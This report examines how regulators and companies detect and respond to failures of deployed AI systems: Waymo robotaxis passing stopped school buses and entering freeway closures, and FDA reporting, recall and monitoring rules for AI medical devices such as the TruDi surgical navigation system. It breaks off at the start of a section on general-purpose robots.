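Fully independent studies are fewer and less informative. In a 2024 Nature Communications study, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automation with about 35,000 crashes of human drivers. The automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash in most situations, but their odds were about five times as high as human drivers' at dawn and dusk, and about twice as high in turns. The study had no mileage data and combined several companies'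 systems, including older ones and driver assistance, so its results neither confirm nor refute Waymo's figure. They are still a reason to check dawn, dusk and turns separately, because a good average can hide a bad result in one kind of situation.

Waymo's evidence for fewer injuries is strong, but its evidence on deaths is inconclusive. At the US average rate, 270 million miles would produce about 3.4 deaths, too few for a firm comparison. That average also covers rural highways and motorcycles, so it is a rough benchmark for city taxis. These figures don't apply to other companies. Tesla's robotaxis use different sensors and software, so assessing their safety would require their mileage, their crash count and a published account of each crash.

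## Waymo robotaxis at school buses and freeway closures

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children. US drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the driver's side, is out. None of the taxis hit anyone, so the federal crash-reporting order did not cover these incidents, and NHTSA learned of them from the news.

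A year later, Waymo's cars drove into freeway lanes closed for roadworks, again without hitting anyone. This time a California regulator took them off the state's freeways in six days. The regulators in the two cases moved at such different speeds largely because the law gives them different powers.

### Who noticed the school-bus fault

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a company files when it recalls a product. Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that release, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to clear the way.

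| Date | Event | Who noticed, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the faulty release widely | Nobody at first |
| September 22 | A Waymo drives around a stopped bus in Atlanta | Someone with a phone, then a local television station |
| September 22 | A Waymo slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on | Waymo's own monitoring |
| October | Waymo's cars pass extended stop arms at a rising rate | Waymo's engineers, who trace the cause |
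| October 17 | NHTSA opens an inquiry | Its staff, from a media report on Atlanta |
| By early November | The Austin school district finds Waymos passing its buses | District staff, from bus cameras |
| November 5–17 | Waymo updates all affected cars | Waymo tells the district on the first day |
| November 20 | The district sends Waymo a letter about 19 incidents | District staff, from bus cameras |
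| December 10 | Waymo recalls the software in 3,067 cars | Waymo's safety board decides on it |
| January 12, 2026 | A Waymo passes a bus in Austin on a remote agent's advice | Federal investigators, from video |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix worked | Its staff, from the dates of the incidents |

Waymo had the earliest and best information. It was tracking how often its cars passed an extended stop arm, a count no outsider had, and its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise. Waymo's form does not give the date its monitoring picked up the September 22 event, which the company only later recognised as the first of a series. Thirty-eight days after that event, on October 30, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release.

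Outsiders depended on luck to learn what the cars had done. The Atlanta footage came from a phone video that the station WXIA-TV aired, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The car came out of a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side while children were getting off on the right. Waymo said that the bus had blocked a driveway the car was leaving, that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children.

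NHTSA opened the inquiry with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which lists no crashes and one media report. Investigators still thought other incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

That inquiry began 25 days after the Atlanta incident. NHTSA acted faster after a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, causing minor injuries. The company told the agency the same day, and the agency opened an inquiry five days later based on the crash report, which the reporting order required because the car had hit someone.

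Austin's bus drivers had not reported any Waymo vehicles passing their stopped buses. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that news from Atlanta led the district to check video from its stop-arm cameras, which record any vehicle that passes a stopped bus. The footage showed incidents going back to the first week of classes in August. Other cities may have missed similar incidents, since a district without cameras on its buses would have little to document. When Education Week (2026) asked, the Los Angeles district had no documented violations and several others did not reply.

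### The letter from Austin and the recall

On November 5, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district (Austin ISD) that it had updated its software. The district's November 20 reply, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reported 19 incidents since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

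Those five incidents do not prove that the fix had failed, because some of the cars may still have been running the old version. Waymo began installing the fix on November 5 and finished on November 17, and the last citation it linked to the fault dates from November 14. If the cars had not yet been updated, Waymo reassured the district almost two weeks too early.

The older incidents should have caused more concern. The district's list starts in August, but Waymo traced the fault to a release that it deployed widely only in mid-September. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the fault, while the district counted 19 incidents. A few cars may have received the release early, and police may not have cited every case, but the discrepancies still suggested that cars might be passing buses for more than one reason.

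The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo disagreed with the district's view of the risk and declined. Four days after the district's letter, the director of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving during those hours or planned to, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall, but she did not order it to do any of these things (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

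Waymo filed the recall on December 10, 23 days after the last car had received the update, so the filing did not change how the cars drove. A software recall is mostly paperwork when the company owns the fleet, because there are no outside owners to notify and no cars to bring in. But the filing committed Waymo to a public account of the fault and the remedy, which NHTSA could later compare with how the cars behaved.

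The inquiry also gave NHTSA access to much better data than its crash order provides. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated December 3, demanded video of incidents that were not reportable as crashes. The agency also asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident, what part remote staff had played, and how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the relevant measure of exposure. Waymo had until January 20, 2026, to answer.

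### The wrong answer on January 12

Eight days before that deadline, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin after first stopping correctly. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, describes the sequence in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., the bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. A car behind it did the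 same. In all, the Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus.

The January 12 incident had a different cause from the fault behind Waymo's recall. In the recalled fault, the software drove on because it judged the car to be in the bus's way. On January 12, the car stayed where it was until a person told it that the bus had no active signals. A bystander could not tell the two problems apart, but fixing the first would not fix the second.

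The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates what the NTSB has found. The NTSB has established that the agent's answer was wrong, but it has not yet determined a probable cause, which would have to explain why the agent got it wrong and why the car relied on the answer.

### Remote assistance as a safeguard

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises a driverless vehicle but does not drive it directly. Waymo explained in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents do not watch the cars continuously. A car sends an agent a specific question, and its software can use or reject the answer. In rare cases, some US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, but Waymo told Congress that this had never happened outside training, according to a Reuters report in Interaksyon, *Waymo defends use of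 remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. Every agent must hold a driver's licence, though a local one is enough in the Philippines. Waymo checks their driving history and criminal record, and tests them for drugs, colour blindness and spatial recognition. These eligibility checks give little information about what agents learn to look for at a school bus.

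Waymo's published response times cover only the one-way signal delay, a median of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. They leave out the time a person needs to look at the picture, understand the question and decide, which is probably several seconds.

Senator Ed Markey's staff asked seven companies about their remote operations and published the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven refused to disclose how often their agents intervene. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can estimate how busy the agents are or how many mistakes to expect. Even agents who were right 99.9% of the time would give ten wrong answers in every 10,000.

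Markey's staff wondered whether the agent in the Austin case lacked a US licence, or whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The first seems unlikely because the agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's exception allowing local licences instead of US ones applies to staff abroad. A delay of a fraction of a second can't explain the answer, since the bus's stop arms were out before the question and still out after the reply. A poor camera angle or a hurried agent could explain it, but the NTSB has not published what the agent saw.

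Every company assured Markey's staff that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but the car in Austin followed such advice. This weakness may be hard to remove. A car requests human help when its software cannot interpret the scene, so the software also has little basis for overruling the answer.

If an agent wrongly answers "Yes", the car waits for half a minute beside a bus that nobody is boarding, whereas a wrong "No" is much more dangerous because the car may drive past children in the road. Waymo could therefore require a second agent to confirm any "No", or keep the car still for as long as its cameras detect anything like a stop arm. Either rule would cause some needless delays, which seems acceptable given the danger.

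Remote staff are more useful for other tasks. The NTSB reported that after the Santa Monica crash, an agent, also in Novi, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The agent had time because the car had already stopped, and a person was needed to make the call.

In March 2026, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff. The NTSB's own investigation continues, and its findings were still preliminary in September 2026. The board, which can recommend changes but cannot order them, has added another Austin incident, from March 25. Soon after the case opened in January 2026, the safety researcher Phil Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

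### Did the fix work?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The public version of NHTSA's filing hides the total number of incidents, as the Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) pointed out.

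"Most" sounds damning, but the period after the fix was longer and Waymo's cars were driving more. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete. At two million miles a week, that comes to 18 million miles. Suppose that NHTSA's later incidents run until the end of March 2026, another 19 weeks. Waymo's weekly mileage passed four million by February, so three million is a fair average for the period, which gives 57 million miles. The fix then lowered the rate per mile if the share of incidents that came after it was below

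57 ÷ (18 + 57) = 76%.

The cars had improved a good deal if the majority was 55%, but had got worse if it was 95%. Miles are also only a stand-in for encounters with school buses, so NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters.

A lower rate would not settle the matter in Waymo's favour, however, because a recall is supposed to remove a defect, and the January 12 case suggests that the cars could still commit the same violation in at least one other way. By then Austin had reported violations from after the fix, yet NHTSA did not open the recall query until 354 days after the fix was complete. The agency's first inquiry was open throughout that time, but Waymo's cars kept driving near school buses.

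Waymo points out that none of the incidents involved a collision. It has also received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). Both that claim and NHTSA's can be true if the later incidents fell mostly between November and March. But a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of incidents, because a citation requires a camera on the bus, someone who reviews the footage, and police who act on it. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. In December 2025, Waymo tested two cars in an Austin car park with seven school buses lent by the district, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

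Human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands of stop-arm violations that Austin recorded that school year. Waymo has argued since December 2025 that its updated cars handle school buses better than people do, a claim that Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported alongside the district's complaint. Waymo may well be right, but the raw numbers do not establish this because human drivers encounter far more buses, and Waymo's recall form mentions human violation rates without giving any.

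Even if Waymo's cars drive better than the average driver, NHTSA has good reason to hold them to a stricter standard, because a software update can correct 3,000 cars in under two weeks, while a fine corrects at most one motorist.

### Freeway closures and the California ban

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone on a freeway, and five more did so on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard.

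Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It decided on a recall on June 8, began updating the software on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25. These dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars. The remedy made the cars better at recognising construction zones and made them slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made its remote agents better able to help a car that had entered one.

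The remedy failed on November 5, when three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes a widely shared video in which an officer had to swerve in front of the car.

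California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that driverless-car companies need to operate in the state. On November 11, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways by changing the company's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. A spokesperson told the broadcaster KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). The DMV will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

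Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets as well. Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). City trips continued, as did freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car.

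### Permit powers compared with recall powers

NHTSA's main tool is the recall, which applies to the product instead of the operator. The agency does not license automated cars, so it has no permit to restrict.

| | Federal recall | California permit |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator must show | The product has a safety defect | Continued operation is a hazard |
| Typical evidence | An engineering account of the cause, mostly from the company's data | Recent incidents, even if nobody yet knows the cause |
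| Time in these cases | 79 days from the first known event to the school-bus recall | Six days from the Route 101 incident to the ban |
| The cars in the meantime | Keep driving unless the company stops them | Stop at once |
| Who has to prove the point | NHTSA, if the company resists a recall | The company, before it may return |
| Reach | Every US car with the software | California only |

The six-day figure makes the permit system look somewhat faster than it was. The DMV had known about the problem since the incidents of May 18, 177 days before the ban, and it cited the failure of earlier restrictions and corrections as a reason for acting. A regulator facing a first offence would probably have moved more cautiously.

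The most important difference is that the DMV could act while the cause was still unknown. To show a defect, NHTSA has to understand a company's software well enough to argue about it. That takes months, and NHTSA is short of staff. The DMV only had to show that Waymo's cars kept driving into places where people were working. It could leave the diagnosis to Waymo, which has the data and now has a commercial reason to find the cause quickly.

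Waymo pulled its cars off freeways one day after the May incidents, faster than either regulator acted and faster than any public authority could have. But the decision was Waymo's, and the company declined when the Austin school district asked for a pause near school buses.

Permit powers also have drawbacks. A regulator that can restrict a service after a few incidents could also do so because of a misleading video. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways as well, a ban moves some passengers into more dangerous cars, although a better overall safety record does not protect road workers from a car that enters a closed lane. The restriction also applies only within the state. If Waymo had not voluntarily paused elsewhere, cars running the same software could have kept driving past closure signs in Phoenix.

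A narrow restriction reduces these drawbacks by stopping the dangerous use while the rest of the service keeps running. California added more tools of this kind in April 2026. Its new rules set standards for remote staff and require more data from companies, the Sierra Daily News reported. Emergency officials may also tell a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The Austin school district had asked for an equally narrow pause of about eight hours a day in November 2025, but it had no permit to attach the condition to.

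## AI-enabled medical devices in the United States

Companies need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell most medical devices that use AI, a power that NHTSA lacks over cars. Once a device is in use, though, the FDA depends mostly on manufacturers and hospitals to report harm.

The FDA had authorised more than 1,600 AI-enabled devices by December 2026, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). Most interpret images. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, of which 692 were in radiology. A smaller number guide surgeons' instruments or work inside the body. All these devices are subject to the same reporting rules, which the FDA designed for hardware such as stents and hip implants.

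### Who must report, and how soon

The deadlines in FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* run from the day a manufacturer or hospital becomes aware of an event.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | A malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
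| Manufacturer | An event that calls for action against an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital | A death that may be related to a device | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury related to a device | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A malfunction that seriously injured nobody | Nobody | None |

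Nursing homes and outpatient clinics have the same reporting duties as hospitals, but doctors' offices have none. If a device seriously injures a patient, the hospital has about 14 calendar days to tell the manufacturer, which then has 30 days to tell the FDA. Even if everyone meets the deadlines, the agency may learn of the injury about 44 days after the hospital did, whereas a carmaker has five days to report a serious crash.

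The last row of the table shows the most important omission. Hospital staff are the first to see most malfunctions, but they don't have to report them. Some manufacturers are also allowed to combine malfunctions into quarterly summaries instead of reporting each one, and 552 of the 903 devices in Ren and colleagues' study were eligible for this.

The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Anyone can search it, and most research on the safety of AI devices in use starts there.

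### Errors that one patient cannot reveal

The reporting rules work well for a pump that stops pumping but badly for software that gives probabilities. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. This need not be a malfunction, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are badly wrong, and a report about any one of the 70 healthy patients would not show it.

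A model's higher error rate for some patients is just as hard to detect. Suppose 1,000 patients have skin cancer, and a detection tool misses it in 5% of the 900 with pale skin and 20% of the 100 with dark skin. Its overall miss rate is 6.5%, or 65 cancers, which is close to the 5% rate for pale skin. A doctor who learns of one missed cancer can't tell whether it belongs to a pattern. Finding the pattern requires the skin colour and true diagnosis of every patient, including those the tool got right.

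A model can also become less accurate while its software stays the same. If x is the information the model receives about a patient and y is whether the patient has the disease, the population it works on is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, for example because a hospital starts treating older patients than those in the training data. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(y | x), changes, so the same readings now imply a different risk. For example, a new virus can cause fever and fast breathing in thousands of people, when those signs used to suggest something else. Neither change counts as an adverse event, so the manufacturer has no duty to report it unless it leads to one.

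Sometimes a tool is so unhelpful that nobody uses it. Babic and colleagues point out that doctors in a busy emergency department may ignore bad advice from software, and they have no reason to report it. A device could then fail completely, and the FDA would have no record of the failure.

### What the reports contain

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports to 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023. A machine that identifies bacteria (319 reports) and a blood glucose meter (275) accounted for 63% of the total. The paper states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure looks too high, because the four largest product categories in the paper's data contain only 82% of the reports.

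Many reports lacked basic information.

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The paper's counts for the second row give 65% instead of 73%, but 65% is still well above the figure for all devices. Location matters a good deal for AI because a model that works in one hospital may fail in another with different patients.

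The number of reports about a device is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Many of the glucose meter's reports described user mistakes, including the use of an expired cartridge, and its manufacturer may have been unusually diligent about reporting. A system that lets hospital staff follow patients' heart readings remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. The whole sample included two deaths, and in both cases the person who reported the death to the manufacturer did not indicate that the device was involved. As with the car crash reports, nobody can turn these counts into rates without knowing how often doctors and patients used each device.

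Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, gives a larger count of at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. Only 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The true share of software faults could be higher, since a nurse who sees a wrong reading often can't tell whether the sensor or the model produced it.

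One of the reports alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images, mislabelled parts of a fetus, but it mentioned no harm to any patient. The software's owner, Samsung Medison, replied that the report did not indicate a safety issue. Another 16 reports alleged that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm or pause, but it did not fully explain the other cases, so outsiders cannot check that conclusion.

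Ren and colleagues looked for warning signs of recalls in MAUDE and in the safety notices that manufacturers must publish in Europe. By August 2024, manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation. But 22 of the 43 had no matching report or notice in either source. The researchers linked records by product and company name, so they may have missed some matches. Even so, the result suggests that many recalls begin with something other than a public report, such as a company's own tests.

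Problems with how people used a device were among the factors most strongly linked to recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such problems, compared with 31 of the other 872. After adjusting for other factors, Ren and colleagues estimated that a usage problem roughly tripled the risk of recall, but the plausible range was from no effect to a tenfold increase. The estimated link between European notices and recalls is partly circular, because a notice often announces the same correction as the recall.

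Other studies suggest that AI devices are recalled sooner than ordinary ones, but less often. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study that linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which Reuters puts at about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 5.8% of AI devices, a lower share than for devices without AI. The age of the devices could explain both findings. Most AI devices are only a few years old, so any recall so far is likely to have come early, and the total will grow as they age.

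### The TruDi sinus surgery reports

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021, its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the system would use machine learning. According to Acclarent, the new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates "the shortest, valid path between two points" that the surgeon chooses.

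TruDi had been on the market for about three years before AI was added. Reuters found that the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury during that time, and reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterward. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. Most of the reports alleged that TruDi had given surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. In one case, cerebrospinal fluid leaked from a patient's nose. In another, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

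Both stroke patients are suing. The same surgeon, Marc Dean, operated on Erin Ralph in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Ralph's lawsuit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" Dean. Fernihough's alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to the product. Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation where something went wrong. The company said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury.

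Reports about TruDi rose roughly ninefold, from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to 25 a year (100 in four years). The same increase could occur with no change in safety if surgeons used TruDi three times as often after 2021 and staff became three times as likely to report a problem. Nobody has published the number of operations. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and a lawsuit may prompt reports about older incidents.

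The AI's role is also uncertain because the alleged error, showing an instrument in the wrong position, can occur without AI. TruDi already located surgeons' instruments before Acclarent added AI, and a navigation system can show the wrong position if the patient's scan is badly aligned with the patient's head. The AI features that Acclarent advertised mark anatomy and plan a route. They could still have contributed, for example if a plausible route on the screen made a surgeon trust a wrong position, but a report of a wrong position does not show that they did.

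Integra is right that the reports do not establish cause, but its statement is less reassuring because nobody has collected the evidence that could. An investigator would need to know which software version was running, whether the AI features were on, what the screen showed and where the instrument actually was. To compare versions, they would also need the number of operations performed with each. Some evidence about the two strokes is before the Texas courts, but protective orders kept Reuters from reviewing it.

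According to Fernihough's lawsuit, an Acclarent representative was in the operating room when her artery burst, so the problem does not seem to have been a lack of witnesses. The surgeon was a consultant to Acclarent, which paid him more than $550,000 between 2014 and 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. These payments don't show that he did anything wrong, but the FDA relies on both surgeons and companies to report problems with devices, and here the two had a financial relationship.

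### Updating a model after authorisation

A company that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply to the FDA again. This requirement is a poor fit for AI models, which developers may want to retrain several times a year. The FDA first proposed a separate route to market for such software, but later moved toward recommendations covering a product's whole life, according to *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a note by the law firm Fenwick.

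Since December 2022, US law has allowed a company to include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes described in it without applying again, provided that the device's intended use stays the same. FDA guidance from December 2024 sets out three parts of a plan: a description of each planned change; a protocol for making the change, including the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results the new version must achieve; and an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

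For example, the maker of software that detects bleeding on head scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. Its protocol could require the new version to find at least 92% of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans and to do no worse than the old version in any age group. If the new version found only 91%, the company could not release it under the plan.

The guidance also asks companies to explain how they will tell users about an update and how they will monitor the device in real use. In the example, the maker might compare the software's results with radiologists' final diagnoses every month and restore the previous version if detection fell below 90%. The law allows the FDA to require notification when a device does not work as intended under its plan. But it sets no standard schedule or measure for monitoring, so the amount depends on what each company proposes and the FDA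 accepts.

These plans are useful against faulty updates like the one that sent Waymo's cars past school buses, but they offer less protection against drift. The plans are optional, and they cover changes the company makes to the model, not changes in the patients. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that under the FDA's quality rules, a design change is what triggers new verification after release. A model that nobody updates could therefore become steadily less accurate without triggering a new test.

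### The FDA's search for a monitoring method

On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It was interested in "identifying and managing performance drift", including by detecting changes in a model's inputs and outputs (quoted in Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). In reply, the American Hospital Association asked for standards for vendors and developers that depend on a device's risk. It also asked the FDA to address the infrastructure that monitoring requires, which many hospitals would struggle to build themselves.

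The request did not lead to a monitoring requirement in the following year. In October 2026, the FDA made it a priority for the next 12 months to finish its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The FDA has also considered accepting more uncertainty before a generative AI product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. It raised the idea in a discussion paper announced on August 18 (FDA, 2026). Companies might have to repeat benchmark tests periodically, have clinicians review samples of the output and watch for declining performance. The law firm Katten notes that they may also have to monitor a product's underlying foundation model, which another company may supply and change. Lenz thinks the FDA may need new legal powers to make this trade-off and says it has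 been reluctant to do so in practice. The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the autumn, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and their advice varied widely.

The FDA already accepts a lot of uncertainty about AI devices. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 2025. Only three devices had studies of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Closer monitoring would be valuable for these devices too, but accepting even less evidence before sale makes sense only once the monitoring works.

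Monitoring also needs staff who understand the software, and the FDA lost many of them in 2025. Current and former employees told Reuters that its main unit of AI scientists for imaging and diagnostics had grown to about 40 people before about 15 were laid off or chose to leave. A second unit, which wrote policy on digital devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. Two former employees said that some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The FDA's parent department said it was still recruiting and applied the same rigorous standards to AI as to other products.

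These figures come from insiders and date from early 2026, so later hiring may have changed them. Much of the scientists' work also took place before devices were authorised. But they also tested whether a model's performance declined over time, and the FDA needs that skill to judge a company's monitoring plan.

### Measuring performance in hospitals

A hospital that watches a model's output can notice some failures long before anyone files a report. In early 2020, several US hospitals were using software from the records company Epic that warned staff when a patient might have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues counted its alerts at 24 hospitals for a 2021 study in *JAMA Network Open* and found that the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% as Covid-19 arrived. The clinical AI committee at the University of Michigan's hospital switched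 the software off in April 2020 because it was raising so many false alarms.

The count of alerts was useful because it was available every day and did not require knowing which patients had sepsis. But a model can raise the usual number of alerts even if more of them are for patients without sepsis, and only a comparison with the true diagnoses would show that.

Such comparisons need many cases. Suppose a model used to find 90% of cancers and now finds only 85%. A hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the decline, with no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of confirmed cancers it must check is about

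n = (1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15))² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 252.

If one scan in 100 shows a cancer, the hospital needs about 25,000 scans to detect the decline. At 10,000 scans a year, that takes two and a half years. Ten such hospitals could detect it in three months by pooling their results, although the average might hide a problem at one of them. Detecting the same decline in a group that makes up a tenth of patients would take ten times as long.

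The FDA has hired ECRI, a non-profit that studies patient safety, to develop pooled monitoring of this kind. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on December 3. According to Yesil, ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data from devices in use and publish the results on public dashboards. On that schedule, full results are unlikely before 2028. ECRI also runs a voluntary network for reporting problems with devices, which it extended to AI errors in 2026. The network may collect reports of events that hospitals have no duty to report, but only if somebody notices them.

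In December 2026, the American College of Radiology launched an accreditation programme that will assess how radiology facilities choose, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). Accreditation can show that a facility has a monitoring process, but not how accurate its models are.

Someone at the hospital also needs the authority to act on the results. ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, told a conference in November 2026 that hospitals should settle "Who has the authority?" before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) divides this authority into three decisions: overriding the device during a procedure, suspending it across a whole unit, and declaring it safe to use again. A surgeon can make the first decision alone, but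 the other two require someone who can see what happened to other patients.

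## General-purpose robots in workplaces and homes

No US agency has to approve a general-purpose robot before a warehouse or a family buys one, whereas the FDA has to authorise higher-risk medical devices before they go on sale. If the robot seriously injures a worker, the employer reports the injury to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). If it injures someone at home, the manufacturer may have to report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Neither agency's rules specifically require anyone to say how AI contributed to the injury.

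### Robots without a fixed program

For decades, most factory robots repeated one programmed movement behind a fence. They were fairly simple to monitor because engineers knew where each robot's arm should be at every moment and could treat any deviation as a fault.

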